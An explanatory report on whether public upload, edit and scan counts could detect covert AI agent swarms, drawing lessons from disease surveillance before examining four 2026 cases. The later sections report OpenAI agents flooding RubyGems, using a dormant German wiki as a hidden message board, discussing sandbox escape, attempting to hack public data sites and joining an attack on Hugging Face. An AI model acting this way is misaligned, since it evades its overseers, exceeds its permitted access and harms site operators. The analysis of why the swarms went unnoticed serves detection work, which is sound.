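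The NAO's original proposal also describes a way to reduce the background. A computer would count every short stretch of genetic code, typically 30 to 40 letters long, instead of counting known viruses. It would then test whether any stretch's count had begun to grow exponentially compared with stable reference genes. Counts for stretches from the same organism would rise together, so investigators could assemble those stretches and identify the organism.

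A public watch could similarly count recurring fragments of code or text in uploads. Most fragments have a baseline near zero, so a few dozen copies of a new one would stand out on a registry where 300 extra uploads would not. This would work only if the agents' uploads shared some code or text. It would also mean testing millions of fragments, many of which spread for innocent reasons, such as being part of a popular template. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Computational threat detection* says it is still unclear how sensitive growth detection is, and how prone to false positives, in complex samples such as sewage.

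### A replicator as a worked example

Zhou and Freeman expected a replicator on household devices to take days to double. The following scenario starts with one copy on day 0 and assumes that the number of copies doubles every three days, that each copy makes one upload a day, and that every registry normally gets 10,000 uploads a day. Nobody has measured such a replicator in the wild.

| Where the uploads go and how the watcher counts them | Copies when the excess reaches 3 SDs | Day |
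|---|---|---|
| One registry, Poisson variation | 300 | 25 |
| One registry, 10% variation | 3,000 | 35 |
| 100 registries, 10% variation, pooled | 30,000 | 45 |
| 100 registries, 10% variation, each watched separately | 300,000 | 55 |

The pooled row assumes that the registries vary independently. Each row has ten times as many copies as the one above it, but the alarm comes only ten days later. If the replicator doubled weekly, the alarm for one registry with 10 per cent variation would come on day 81, and each tenfold increase in copies would delay it by 23 days. Better detection therefore brings the alarm forward most when the replicator is slow.

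The least certain assumption is that each copy uploads once a day. If each copy uploaded only once every 100 days, every alarm in the table would come 20 days later, with 100 times as many copies running. A replicator that spread between television boxes without using a package registry would never appear in these counts.

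## How well has disease surveillance worked in practice?

Most evaluations of health departments' systems since 2001 found that daily counts showed large citywide waves of flu and stomach illness, sometimes weeks before older methods did, but almost none of the small outbreaks that investigators knew about from other sources.

### New York City: large waves and missed outbreaks

After the attacks of September 2001, New York City's health department began collecting data each morning on the previous day's emergency department visits. Its software sorted patients' complaints into syndromes such as fever or vomiting, then looked for citywide rises in each syndrome and for clusters around one hospital or postcode. *Syndromic Surveillance in Public Health Practice, New York City* (Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues, 2004) describes the first full year, which covered 2.5 million visits to 39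 emergency departments.

The system's best result was an early warning of flu. On 25 December 2001, visits for breathing problems set off the first in a week of citywide alarms. Laboratories saw a rise in positive flu tests two weeks later, and the doctors who regularly report flu-like illness saw a rise in cases a week after that. Over the year, 35 of the 44 citywide alarms for fever and breathing problems came during peak flu activity. Of the 42 alarms for diarrhoea and vomiting, 36 came during three waves of illness that were probably norovirus or rotavirus.

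The two-week lead over the laboratories came from faster reporting. When the department later sorted cases by the day people fell ill, the rise in visits coincided with the rise in positive tests. A public watch could gain time in the same way, because upload counts are available within minutes, while a developer's disclosure can take months.

Local alarms were much less useful. The system raised 98 in the first year, and follow-up confirmed none as an outbreak, although staff tested few patients. The department had set the threshold to allow one false alarm per 100 days on each statistical test. Mapping four syndromes by both hospital and postcode made eight tests, which should have produced about 29 false alarms a year. The system raised more than three times that many alarms, though some of the extra ones may have been small outbreaks that nobody confirmed. Anyone monitoring web counts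 should expect a similar discrepancy, and should measure the false alarm rate on stored data before quoting one.

Balter and colleagues started instead with outbreaks that the health department already knew about. Between November 2001 and August 2004, the department investigated 49 outbreaks of stomach illness, each with more than ten people ill. The emergency-department system detected none of them, and investigators could not link any of its 138 local alarms for stomach illness to an outbreak.

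In 36 of the 49 outbreaks, few or no patients went to an emergency department. In two more, many patients were visitors who had left the city before they fell ill. Patients in the other 11 went to the city's emergency departments, but some chose hospitals outside the surveillance system and some arrived over several days or weeks. In a few cases, staff logged a whole group under a label such as "school incident", which the software could not assign to a syndrome.

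The most common cause, low care-seeking, would also affect an online count, since agents that never use a platform don't appear in its totals. Online monitoring would also have gaps like those in hospital coverage, because a swarm may well choose a registry or wiki that nobody is monitoring.

In one of the missed outbreaks, about 150 children at a grade school became ill. Sixty-five of them went to the same emergency department, where a doctor reported the outbreak to the city that day, but the hospital was not part of the system. Heffernan and colleagues mention what seems to be the same outbreak and conclude that the system would have detected it if the hospital had taken part.

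Balter and colleagues reran the analysis with the hospital's data and were less optimistic. The school's postcode had six diarrhoea cases against an expected 0.2, enough to trigger an alarm. But the system had raised many local alarms with more excess cases than that, so staff would probably not have investigated this one. Counting only children aged 5 to 17 produced stronger alarms, but running every analysis separately for four age groups and three combinations of symptoms would have added 296 alarms a year. Splitting online upload counts by topic or account age will likewise reveal smaller swarms but produce more alarms to check.

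Confirming an alarm was slow even when the rise was large. In February 2004 the city had 1,803 visits for vomiting over two days, 21 per cent more than expected. The department sent 20 sampling kits to clinics and got samples back from ten children, four of whom tested positive for norovirus. Those results arrived on 24 March, more than five weeks after the alarm. Monitoring based on public data could partly avoid this delay, because an outsider can usually inspect the software packages behind a jump in uploads the same day.

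### Minnesota: outbreaks too small for the count

Yih, Abrams and colleagues ran a similar test on clinic visits in *Ambulatory-Care Diagnoses as Potential Indicators of Outbreaks of Gastrointestinal Illness*. Their data came from a health plan with 240,000 members, about 8 per cent of the population of the Minneapolis–St Paul area. They applied a scan statistic to diagnoses from February 2001 to January 2003, as if they were monitoring them day by day, and compared its alarms with 110 outbreaks of stomach illness that the state health department had found by other means.

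An alarm counted as a match if it was within 5 kilometres of an outbreak and came between a week before the first known exposure and a week after the investigation began. At the loosest threshold, the system raised 58 alarms, when chance would have produced about 52. Seventeen matched an outbreak. To test whether chance could explain these matches, the researchers shuffled the dates and places of the alarms 999 times. The real alarms did not match outbreaks significantly more often than the shuffled ones.

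Three of the strongest alarms coincided with outbreaks, but the health department ruled out a connection because so few of the patients had sought care. The system identified none of the 110 outbreaks with any certainty. A few of the weaker matches could have been real, but nobody investigated them in depth.

Yih and colleagues' main explanation is that about two-thirds of Minnesota's foodborne outbreaks come from viruses such as norovirus, and most people recover from these without seeing a doctor. It probably mattered just as much that only 8 per cent of the population was in the plan. The median outbreak had seven recognised cases, so an outbreak of that size would have included, on average, about half a plan member. That person would still have had to visit a clinic to appear in the data, so no statistical method could have found such an outbreak.

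An online count would share only part of this problem, because a registry's total includes every upload to it. But a swarm that adds two or three uploads to a busy site is as undetectable as seven cases of norovirus in a metropolitan area.

Searching the text of patients' complaints can reveal small clusters. In Miami-Dade County in 2008, O'Connell, Zhang and colleagues searched emergency-department complaints for the names of particular diseases (*Innovative Uses for Syndromic Surveillance*, 2010). On one evening the search found five patients who had come to the same hospital within about two hours. One reported meningococcemia, a dangerous bacterial infection of the blood, and four reported exposure to it. Five visits were too few to raise an automatic alarm, and the hospital had not phoned the health department. Staff followed up and gave preventive treatment to 36 close contacts.

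Over ten months the search flagged 1,813 of 740,320 visits, or about six a day, which is a manageable number to read. Of those flagged, 58 per cent were relevant. The others included a visit for a chicken bone in the throat, which the software had misclassified as chickenpox. A watcher could similarly search new packages and wiki edits for wording or code seen in earlier swarms, but this would find only swarms that resembled those.

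### Earlier warning of seasonal waves

Counts have worked best for detecting illnesses that affect a whole region. *New York City Syndromic Surveillance Systems*, by Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues, reports that the city's ambulance calls showed flu epidemics two to three weeks before traditional surveillance did. In England, a simple rule could give hospitals up to four weeks' warning of norovirus. It raised an alarm when at least 4 per cent of calls to a health helpline were about vomiting for two consecutive weeks. A Swedish system based on web searches was two to three weeks ahead of laboratory reports of norovirus.

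*Early Detection and Monitoring of Gastrointestinal Infections Using Syndromic Surveillance* (Adedire, Love and colleagues, 2024) reviews 29 studies from ten countries and includes both the English and Swedish results. Sixteen of the studies suggested that symptom counts could detect stomach infections earlier than traditional methods. Another four supported this with reservations, seven were unclear, and two found no such advantage.

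The review by Adedire and colleagues is weaker support for early detection than it appears. It relied on each study's own authors to judge whether the system was useful. It also excluded outbreaks from contaminated food and water, the kind the Minnesota system mostly missed. New York's first-year study is among the 16 favourable ones even though it confirmed no local outbreak. The review therefore supports using counts for seasonal waves but provides little evidence about smaller events.

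The most recent large validation, *Establishing and validating syndromic surveillance of gastrointestinal infections* (Baum, Dörre and colleagues, 2025), comes from Germany and analysed 864,353 emergency visits between January 2019 and June 2023. Stomach infections accounted for 2.1 per cent of them. The weekly number of visits for stomach infections correlated most strongly with the number of laboratory-confirmed infections reported one week later. The correlation was 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only 0.22 for patients over 80.

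Only 7 of the 43 available emergency departments had complete enough data for the study, which was retrospective and compared trends without testing an alarm rule. Both series fell sharply early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and one large shared fall can raise a correlation considerably. The one-week lead is still useful, and the Robert Koch Institute added the count to its regular reports in December 2023.

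A swarm large enough to raise activity on many platforms at once would resemble these seasonal waves and would probably show up in counts. But health departments know roughly when flu will come and what it looks like in their data, and nobody yet knows either of these things about swarms.

### Google Flu Trends: a proxy that drifted

In November 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from people's Google searches. Its estimates came out a week or two before official figures. Of all the systems here, it most resembles a public system for detecting AI agents, because it used counts of online behaviour that a private company's decisions could change.

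Google's engineers began with the 50 million most common searches in the United States. They compared each search's weekly numbers from 2003 to 2007 with CDC data on the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. An automated procedure kept the 45 searches that matched best. With so many candidates and only 1,152 data points to match, some unrelated searches were bound to fit. The engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, whose season, like the flu season, is in winter.

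Many of the remaining searches were only indirectly about flu. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that 48 per cent of the search volume in the original model concerned complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and only 8 per cent concerned the symptoms of flu itself.

A new strain of flu, H1N1, reached the United States in spring 2009, and Flu Trends missed its first wave. After Google revised the model, it overestimated flu in the winter of 2012–13. The table shows the peak share of visits for flu-like illness in each outbreak, taken from *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013). The national figures cover doctor visits, and New York's cover emergency department visits. For New York in 2009, Google had an estimate only for the whole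 state.

| Outbreak | Recorded peak | Google's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, spring 2009 | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| New York City, spring 2009 | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| United States, 2012–13 | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| New York City, 2012–13 | 5.9% | 12.7% |

Over the whole spring wave, the increase above the normal level was more than 30 times larger in the CDC's national data than in Google's estimates. Yet the two series rose and fell nearly in step, with an R² of 0.91 (1 is a perfect match). Olson and colleagues therefore advise against judging such systems by correlation alone, and recommend comparing the start, peak and total size of each outbreak. This is also a reason for some caution about the German result.

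Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, suggest several reasons for the miss in 2009. People searched less for pneumonia and bronchitis during this outbreak than in earlier flu seasons. It also began in spring, and people may describe flu differently outside winter. Searches for "symptoms of flu", a more direct measure, still followed the real level of illness closely. The revised model fitted the spring wave well, but Google had built it with data from that wave, so the fit was not a fair test.

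The later overestimates probably had more than one cause. The usual explanation for 2012–13 is that news coverage led healthy people to search for flu. But the overestimates had already begun in August 2011, and they occurred in 100 of the next 108 weeks. Google also announced in June 2011 that its search engine was suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes may well have increased searches about flu without any increase in flu. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that the estimated peak in 2012–13 also came three weeks late.

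By then, a forecast made from three-week-old CDC figures was more accurate than Flu Trends. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, a review of online outbreak surveillance.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) criticised Flu Trends in *Twitter* but maintained that its problems are not inherent to this kind of data. There is good evidence for that view, since combining Google's estimates with the older CDC figures gave smaller errors than using either alone. New York's emergency-department counts were also available within about a day, as quickly as Google's estimates, and showed the 2009 wave clearly.

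Monitoring for online swarms would be at least as prone to this kind of drift. Cloudflare's bot share jumped in September 2026, apparently because the company had changed its labels, and any platform can change its sign-up page or spam filter without telling outsiders. Choosing series by how well they matched past swarms would also repeat Google's mistake with far less data, because only a handful of swarms are known. It would be better to choose counts that a swarm has to raise in order to do its work.

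### BioWatch: harmless relatives of the target

BioWatch is an American programme that samples the air for germs that an attacker might release. The Department of Homeland Security started it in 2003 and placed samplers in more than 30 cities. Staff collect the samplers' filters by hand, and laboratories test them for the DNA of selected germs, so a result can take 36 hours. The programme cost nearly $87 million in the 2015 fiscal year.

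GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015), an audit for Congress, reports that BioWatch laboratories declared 149 positive results from 2003 to 2014, about one a month, and that none came from an attack. All of them involved tests for two kinds of bacteria, and most involved the one that causes tularemia, or rabbit fever. The auditors attribute the tularemia results to a harmless, naturally occurring relative of that bacterium. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to find out how common such relatives were.

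The Department of Homeland Security objected to calling BioWatch's alarms "false positives" because the tests had detected the DNA they were designed to find. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011) rejects this objection because the purpose of an alarm in operation is to indicate an attack. Similarly, if a swarm detector raises an alarm over a surge in uploads from a popular new tool, the alarm is a false positive even though the surge is real.

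Repeated false alarms made officials reluctant to act. In 2005, a false alarm in Washington led officials to consider closing the National Mall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). Local officials heard of the detection only four or five days after the event. Some public health officials told the 2011 inquiry that they would probably wait for people to fall ill before giving out preventive drugs. Waiting would lose most of the time that BioWatch was supposed to save.

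The programme eventually reduced its false alarms. In 2011 it set a stricter standard for a positive result, and by the end of 2012 it had introduced tests that could separate the tularemia bacterium from its relatives. There were no further positive results up to the end of 2014. It is much less certain that the system would detect a real attack. The department said the system could detect one large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO found that the department lacked reliable evidence for this, and nobody can test the system by releasing live germs in a city.

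A system for detecting covert swarms would certainly have this problem too, because lawful agents can resemble covert ones. Once scientists looked, they found a DNA difference that BioWatch could use to tell harmless bacteria from dangerous ones, but an upload count contains nothing comparable. Swarm detection would have one advantage over BioWatch, which is that its operators could test its sensitivity during normal operation by adding harmless marked uploads.

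### Sewage monitoring

Sewage sampling can detect infections whether or not people see a doctor. This is especially helpful with polio, which causes no symptoms in most infected people. In 2022, routine sampling in London found a poliovirus derived from the live vaccine in sewage collected over several months. Health authorities offered an extra vaccine dose to all children aged 1 to 9 in the city, and no case of paralysis appeared there.

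New York State had the opposite experience that summer. Doctors diagnosed polio in a paralysed man in Rockland County before anyone tested the area's stored sewage samples for the virus. The state already had the samples from monitoring COVID-19, and laboratories later found that the virus had been present weeks before he fell ill.

London's system worked because it looked for a specific virus that should not have been there, so the first few detections were enough. Upload counts are less specific. The Rockland County case supports keeping copies of public data even when there is no alarm, because a watcher can search them again once somebody knows what to look for.

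### What doctors and news reports noticed first

Many of the best-known outbreaks were discovered because one person noticed something odd. In 2001 a doctor in Florida suspected anthrax after examining a patient's spinal fluid, and the patient became the first diagnosed victim of the anthrax letters. In December 2019 a hospital doctor in Wuhan reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases that turned out to be COVID-19. A few days later ProMED, an email service that collects outbreak reports from news and social media, alerted readers worldwide.

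In 1993, when a parasite contaminated Milwaukee's drinking water, the health department learned of the outbreak through informal reports of widespread absences and heavy sales of diarrhoea medicine, both of which can be counted. Balter and colleagues cite later analyses suggesting that a system tracking such data could have detected the rise weeks earlier. That is encouraging, but the analysts already knew that an outbreak had happened and roughly when, which makes a rise in old data much easier to find.

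Doctors detect small outbreaks because they see individual patients. A doctor who recognises anthrax will be alarmed by a single case, which would add only one fever visit to a daily total. The online equivalent is a maintainer or researcher who reads a strange package. RubyGems' maintainers noticed the surge in May within a day but mistook its cause, so this kind of detection also depends on people knowing what agent activity looks like. A public watch should give maintainers and researchers an easy way to report what they find.

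### Following events that are already known

Defenders of symptom counts often reply that the systems are useful for situational awareness, which means tracking the size, location and course of a known event, and that early detection is the wrong test. In the review by Adedire and colleagues, 27 of the 29 studies described this kind of routine monitoring.

The 2009 pandemic supports the defenders. New York learned it had the new flu strain from an outbreak in Queens, and counts of flu-like illness then rose across much of the country. The emergency-department system gave the city a daily measure of the wave, which was larger than any other that decade, though it did not discover the strain. After the blackout of August 2003, the system showed a citywide rise in diarrhoea, and the health department advised people to throw away food that might have spoiled.

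Even this measure can mislead. In the first weeks of the pandemic, people went to the doctor with milder illness than usual, so the counts rose faster than infections did. Publicity about a swarm could inflate online counts in a similar way if curious people began running their own experiments.

Defenders also say that surveillance provides reassurance. New York's counts stayed normal during the 2004 Republican National Convention, which was good evidence that there had been no large attack. But the same system had missed local outbreaks, so normal counts were poor evidence against a small attack.

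The defenders are probably right that counts are better at following large events than at discovering small ones, but there is little evidence that following them prevents much harm. Balter and colleagues call the benefit for preventing illness uncertain, because for norovirus and rotavirus the department could offer little beyond advice to wash hands and keep sick children at home. Adedire and colleagues did not examine costs and benefits.

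The case may be somewhat stronger for agent swarms, because investigators can do more once they know about one. If they identified a swarm on one registry, they could use stored counts from other platforms to decide where else to look and to check whether the activity had stopped after the developer said it had. Somebody would still have to discover the first swarm by other means. The monitoring need not cost much. New York ran all its symptom-monitoring systems for about $150,000 a year in direct costs, including routine follow-up of alarms.

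## Did public counts reveal the agent swarms of 2026?

Three of the four best-documented swarms of 2026 left visible signs in public counts or logs while the agents were still active, but no outsider recognised any of them as AI agents until late August. The fourth swarm attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, in July. Its agents organised the attack on a server inside OpenAI, where outsiders had nothing to count.

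The table below shows the detection record for each case. Lead time lost is the time between the earliest alarm that public data could have triggered and the first correct public explanation. The alarm dates are illustrative because they are based on dates and totals in investigators' reports, not on a detection rule applied to each day's count.

| Case | First trace | First possible public alarm | First human notice | Correct public explanation | Lead time lost |
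|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | 5 May | 11 or 12 May | 11 May, as an attack | 11 September | About 122 days |
| DseWiki | 24 May | 26 to 30 May | 2 June, as spam | 4 September | 97 to 101 days |
| urlquery | 6 March, with weaker traces from November 2025 | Mid-April, and only with a narrow count | None known before September | 23 September | About 160 days |
| Hugging Face | 12 May, inside OpenAI | None | 27 June, by OpenAI staff | July, with full reports on 26 August | None to lose |

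### RubyGems: a prompt alarm and the wrong explanation

The agents uploaded their first package to RubyGems on 5 May, but one extra package is too few to detect in a daily total. On Monday 11 May an automated monitor run by the security company Mend.io flagged more than 120 new packages, according to the company's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*. A far larger wave followed within a day, and RubyGems closed sign-ups on 12 May. In status notices reproduced in IsDown's *Temporarily disabling new user registrations* (2026), RubyGems blamed "an ongoing DDoS attack", meaning a flood of traffic intended to overwhelm a site. The uploads had stopped by early on 13 May, and sign-ups reopened on 16 May.

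Estimates of the number of packages differ widely. According to the notice of 13 May, RubyGems had removed more than 500 by then. *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government* (Edwards, 2026) listed 155 packages and versions, but covered only a cluster that collected pages from British council websites. Kitts and colleagues later counted over 2,000 packages from 11 and 12 May. Mend.io, writing during the clean-up, put the number in the tens of thousands, far more than any other count. Kitts and colleagues' count is probably the most reliable, because they worked through the packages themselves.

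Whether 2,000 packages would have set off an alarm depends on the registry's normal rate of publication. ThreatRoundup's *One Push Key Was All It Took to Run Code on RubyGems.org* (2026) reports that users published 29,100 gems (Ruby packages) between 5 October and 4 November, or about 939 a day. The attack came five months earlier, in May. The normal rate may well have been lower then, which would have made the surge more conspicuous.

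If the agents split their uploads evenly over the two days, they added about 1,000 a day and roughly doubled the daily total. The table shows how unusual that increase would be for different amounts of ordinary day-to-day variation.

| Ordinary variation | SD | Extra uploads needed at 3 SDs | Extra uploads needed at 4.75 SDs | Size of a 1,000-upload excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson only | 31 | 92 | 146 | 33 SDs |
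| 10% | 99 | 296 | 469 | 10 SDs |
| 20% | 190 | 571 | 904 | 5.3 SDs |
| 30% | 283 | 850 | 1,346 | 3.5 SDs |

A three-SD rule would have raised an alarm in every row. The strict threshold of 4.75 SDs would have missed the surge only if counts varied by 30 per cent.

The alarm would not have been faster than Mend.io's monitor, though. If only a few hundred of the packages arrived on 11 May, a watcher might have had to wait for the total for 12 May, and RubyGems had closed sign-ups by the end of that day. Hourly counts could have shortened that wait. Download counts would not have helped, since Edwards found that many of the packages had few or no downloads.

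The agents came back with five packages on 26 and 27 May and another 83 on 18 June. Even with only Poisson variation, 83 extra uploads are 2.7 standard deviations above the expected total, just below the alarm threshold. With 10 per cent variation, they are less than one standard deviation above it. The total would therefore have revealed the May surge, which everybody had noticed anyway, but not the agents' return.

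A narrower count might have caught the June batch. Kitts and colleagues found that 1,397 of the packages mentioned the same outside web service, which few ordinary Ruby packages have reason to do. A count of new packages mentioning that service, started after the May attack, would have had a baseline close to zero.

A watcher would also have had to correct the baseline, because new accounts fell to zero for four days while sign-ups were closed. A rule that treated those days as normal could easily have raised a false alarm when sign-ups reopened. The baseline should exclude the whole period from 11 to 16 May.

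Somebody was already watching RubyGems, and news of the attack was public within a day, but early accounts failed to explain it. The Hacker News reported in its first story that nobody knew who was behind the attack. SecurityWeek noted that end users did not seem to be the target, which made the motive harder to guess. On 13 May, Edwards offered four possibilities: registry spam, a proof-of-concept worm, a deliberate test of the registry, and an automated scraper using RubyGems for storage.

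The scraper explanation was close to the truth. But Edwards also took one detail of the code as a sign of "confident, experienced Ruby authorship", and Mend.io concluded that "Someone planned this" because the choice of targets was consistent. Neither mentioned AI agents. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports that everyone was puzzled about why an attacker would go to such trouble for council calendars and agendas that anybody could read.

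Blaming a human attacker was a reasonable mistake in May. Judging by past attacks, a human was much more likely to be responsible, and no comparable swarm was publicly known yet. In the same week, attackers also compromised 172 packages on two other registries, in what Mend.io describes as a separate campaign.

The correct explanation for the activity on RubyGems came only a week after people learned what such a swarm looked like. The report on DseWiki came out on 4 September, and on 11 September Kitts and colleagues published evidence that the same kind of agents had been at work on RubyGems. They used packages the agents had uploaded in May and June, so the data had been there all summer. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used the registry "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", as Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*.

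### DseWiki: a moderator with no one to tell

DseWiki, the German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, had received 20 edits in the ten years before the agents made their first successful edit on 24 May. The agents first posted lists of links. On 2 June a moderator noticed the posts and started deleting them as spam, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026).

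Activity jumped on 16 June, and the agents began addressing one another openly. They made about 13,000 edits in the following week, then stopped abruptly on 22 June, except for a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

Published totals for the agents' posts or edits range from about 15,000 to 18,000, probably because the sources count different things. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* gives about 18,000 posts but nearly 17,000 identified agent edits. According to collusion.wiki, the agents used several sites, but most of their activity was on DseWiki, so the higher figure may include other wikis on the same host. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, which is compatible with both figures.

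None of these totals shows how many agents there were. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 self-given names, with about five messages per name, but one agent can use several names and several agents can share one.

The sources also differ on how long it lasted. Ars Technica's figure of six weeks matches the period from 24 May to 2 July. The "roughly two months" in Fortune (2026) fits better if the count starts on 11 May, when the researchers first saw agents trying to edit a different public wiki.

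A wiki this quiet needs its own rule, such as a simple one that raises an alarm when the wiki receives edits on three different days within a week. The rule counts days instead of edits, so a person who corrects the same page six times in an evening counts once. If DseWiki's 20 edits had fallen at random over the ten years, such a week would occur about once in 1,100 years. Across 10,000 similar wikis, it would occur about nine times a year.

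The agents would have set off this alarm between 26 and 30 May, three to seven days before the moderator noticed anything. They made edits on 26 of the 30 days up to 22 June, so they must have edited on at least three of the first seven days.

By then the excess was probably enormous. If the agents made at least 15,000 edits in all and 13,000 of them in the busiest week, they made roughly 2,000 on about 21 other active days. That averages nearly 100 a day, about five times the number of edits the wiki had received in the whole previous decade.

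In practice, false alarms would be far more common than nine a year, because many abandoned wikis attract advertising spam. Somebody who followed up the alarm in May would have found lists of links that look a lot like spam, and might well have made the moderator's mistake. The posts were much easier to interpret after 16 June, when the agents were openly asking each other for answers. The public report came 80 days after that date, which is a fairer estimate of the time lost than the 97 to 101 days in the table.

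The moderator of a nearly dead German wiki spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting strange pages one by one, tens of hours of work in total (Business Today, 2026). Most public series will never get such close attention. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* states that nobody noticed until late August, but that is true only of the explanation. The moderator had no obvious place to report thousands of strange posts, and no way of knowing that Ruby programmers had been puzzling over something similar three weeks earlier.

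The clean-up also permanently erased some of the deleted pages, because DseWiki keeps old copies only of edits above a certain length. Anyone who had saved the wiki's list of recent changes as it was updated would at least still have the number of edits.

DseWiki also has a public log of its visitors' network addresses, which nobody seems to have followed at the time. Addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared in it on 21 June, the day before the agents stopped, and 33 of them visited on 26 June. A reader of the log could have seen that people at an AI company were suddenly visiting an abandoned wiki.

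The same alarm rule would have been less reliable on smaller targets. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher between May and July, or about one every three days. The rule would probably have caught them within a few weeks if nobody else was editing the wiki, but the count would have looked normal if the teacher was also editing it every few days.

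### urlquery and Vanderbilt: public logs that nobody read

urlquery.net is a web-scanning service like urlscan.io. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, searched its public log and found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, spread between November 2025 and September 2026. The research organisation Transluce published their work, including a chart of the scans per day.

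The series starts in November with bursts of requests for theme-park statistics and Thai government data. The researchers have only moderate confidence that agents made these requests. On 6 March, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement figures began using the service more elaborately, and thousands of similar requests followed from mid-April. These requests collapsed on the same day as the activity on DseWiki, though some appeared as late as 16 September.

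Testing an alarm rule on this case would be circular, even though it is the only one of the four with a daily series that begins months before the main activity. Cable and colleagues picked out these scans after other researchers had described the swarms, when they already knew what the agents' requests looked like. The resulting series has almost no background, so any rule would raise an alarm on it. Someone watching in April would have had to work from everyone's scans, not just the agents'.

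Suppose urlquery normally received 10,000 public scans a day with 10 per cent variation, giving an SD of about 1,005. If nearly all the agents' 30,000 scans fell between mid-April and 22 June, they averaged about 430 a day, or 0.43 SDs. A single-day rule would hardly ever detect that. A CUSUM with a threshold of 5 takes an average of 38 days to detect even a slightly larger rise, so its alarm would have come in late May at best. Only the busiest days might have stood out, since the chart's scale runs up to 3,000 scans a day.

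Counting scans separately for each target website would have been far more sensitive. Few people have reason to run a security scan on a page of Thai drug statistics, so a few dozen in a day would be very odd. The mid-April date in the table depends on someone counting this way, which means sorting the log by website every day and paying attention to the result.

The delay mattered because the agents went on to try to hack three public data providers, including an Australian government health site, after ordinary requests had failed. These attempts took place between 25 May and 21 June, the earliest about 40 days after the surge in scans began. None of the attempts visible in the log seems to have succeeded, but Cable and colleagues point out that the public record is incomplete because users can also make private scans.

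Vanderbilt University's public statistics page came closest to showing the agents' behaviour in a plain count. Nolan reports that the page listed tens of thousands of hits for a single campus news address. The researcher Kenneth DeGraff linked some of the agents' activity to the statistics page, where a public log also contained their queries for crime statistics.

The number of hits alone could have come from a popular article, since news stories occasionally get that many readers, but the queries clearly did not come from readers. Nolan gives no dates for the hits, so it is impossible to calculate how early anyone could have raised an alarm. The university published the count, but nobody outside was reading it. Nobody outside urlquery was reading its published log either.

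### What the series would have shown together

The public traces overlap a good deal in time. Agents used urlquery heavily from mid-April, flooded RubyGems on 11 and 12 May, and first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May. By the third week of June they were active on all three kinds of site, making thousands of edits on DseWiki, still running scans on urlquery, and publishing 83 new packages on RubyGems.

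An alarm that required several totals to rise on the same day would still have worked poorly. The RubyGems surge came 12 days before the first edit on DseWiki, and the 83 packages uploaded in June were too few to noticeably raise the total. Grouping the activity by subject would have worked better. The agents who uploaded packages in June sought 49 of the same files as the agents on the wiki, according to Kitts and colleagues, and many of the scans on urlquery targeted the same data sources. Someone who sorted uploads, edits and scans by the websites they mentioned could have noticed the same obscure statistics pages in three unrelated places.

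That is some support for scan statistics that treat a topic as a place, but less than it appears, because the list of files came from months-old evidence that researchers had already attributed to agents. In June, a watcher would have had to track thousands of possible subjects, some of which would have coincided by chance.

Activity on two unrelated sites collapsed on 22 June, four days after the last known upload to RubyGems. Interest in a popular new tool or a news story usually fades over several days, and two separate groups of spammers would be unlikely to give up on the same day. The rules borrowed from disease surveillance detect only rises. A second CUSUM for falls would take almost no extra work, and a simultaneous fall on several sites would suggest that one operator had switched something off.

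### Hugging Face: nothing for outsiders to count

Agents inside OpenAI first left one another messages on the company's package server on 12 May, according to the timeline on collusion.wiki. The message board behind the Hugging Face attack appeared on the evening of 8 July, during a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. More than 50 of them found it within a few hours.

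METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. That is about 14,000 a day, nearly as many as the agents on DseWiki posted in their entire stay. About 700 agents went on to join the attack, which METR dates from 11 July and collusion.wiki from 9 July.

No public data series would have shown any of this. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from its own logs, according to the law firm Steptoe. The company's public pages show how many models it hosts and how often people download them, and an intrusion into its servers could leave both numbers unchanged.

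OpenAI had two warnings from its own totals. On 27 June, a security alert flagged unusual network activity. Staff correctly traced it to the company's tests and decided the run could continue. Between 4 and 6 July, the package server failed under the load from agents, and OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt the server. Even if the earlier date for the attack on Hugging Face is right, the alert came 12 days before it. According to Willison, OpenAI discovered the attack on 19 July, six days after it ended.

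The people who responded to these internal alarms knew that AI agents were behind the rise and whose agents they were, which an outsider watching public data would struggle to find out. Even with that advantage, they misjudged what the agents were doing. METR's investigators could not make a full count even afterwards, because they had over a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

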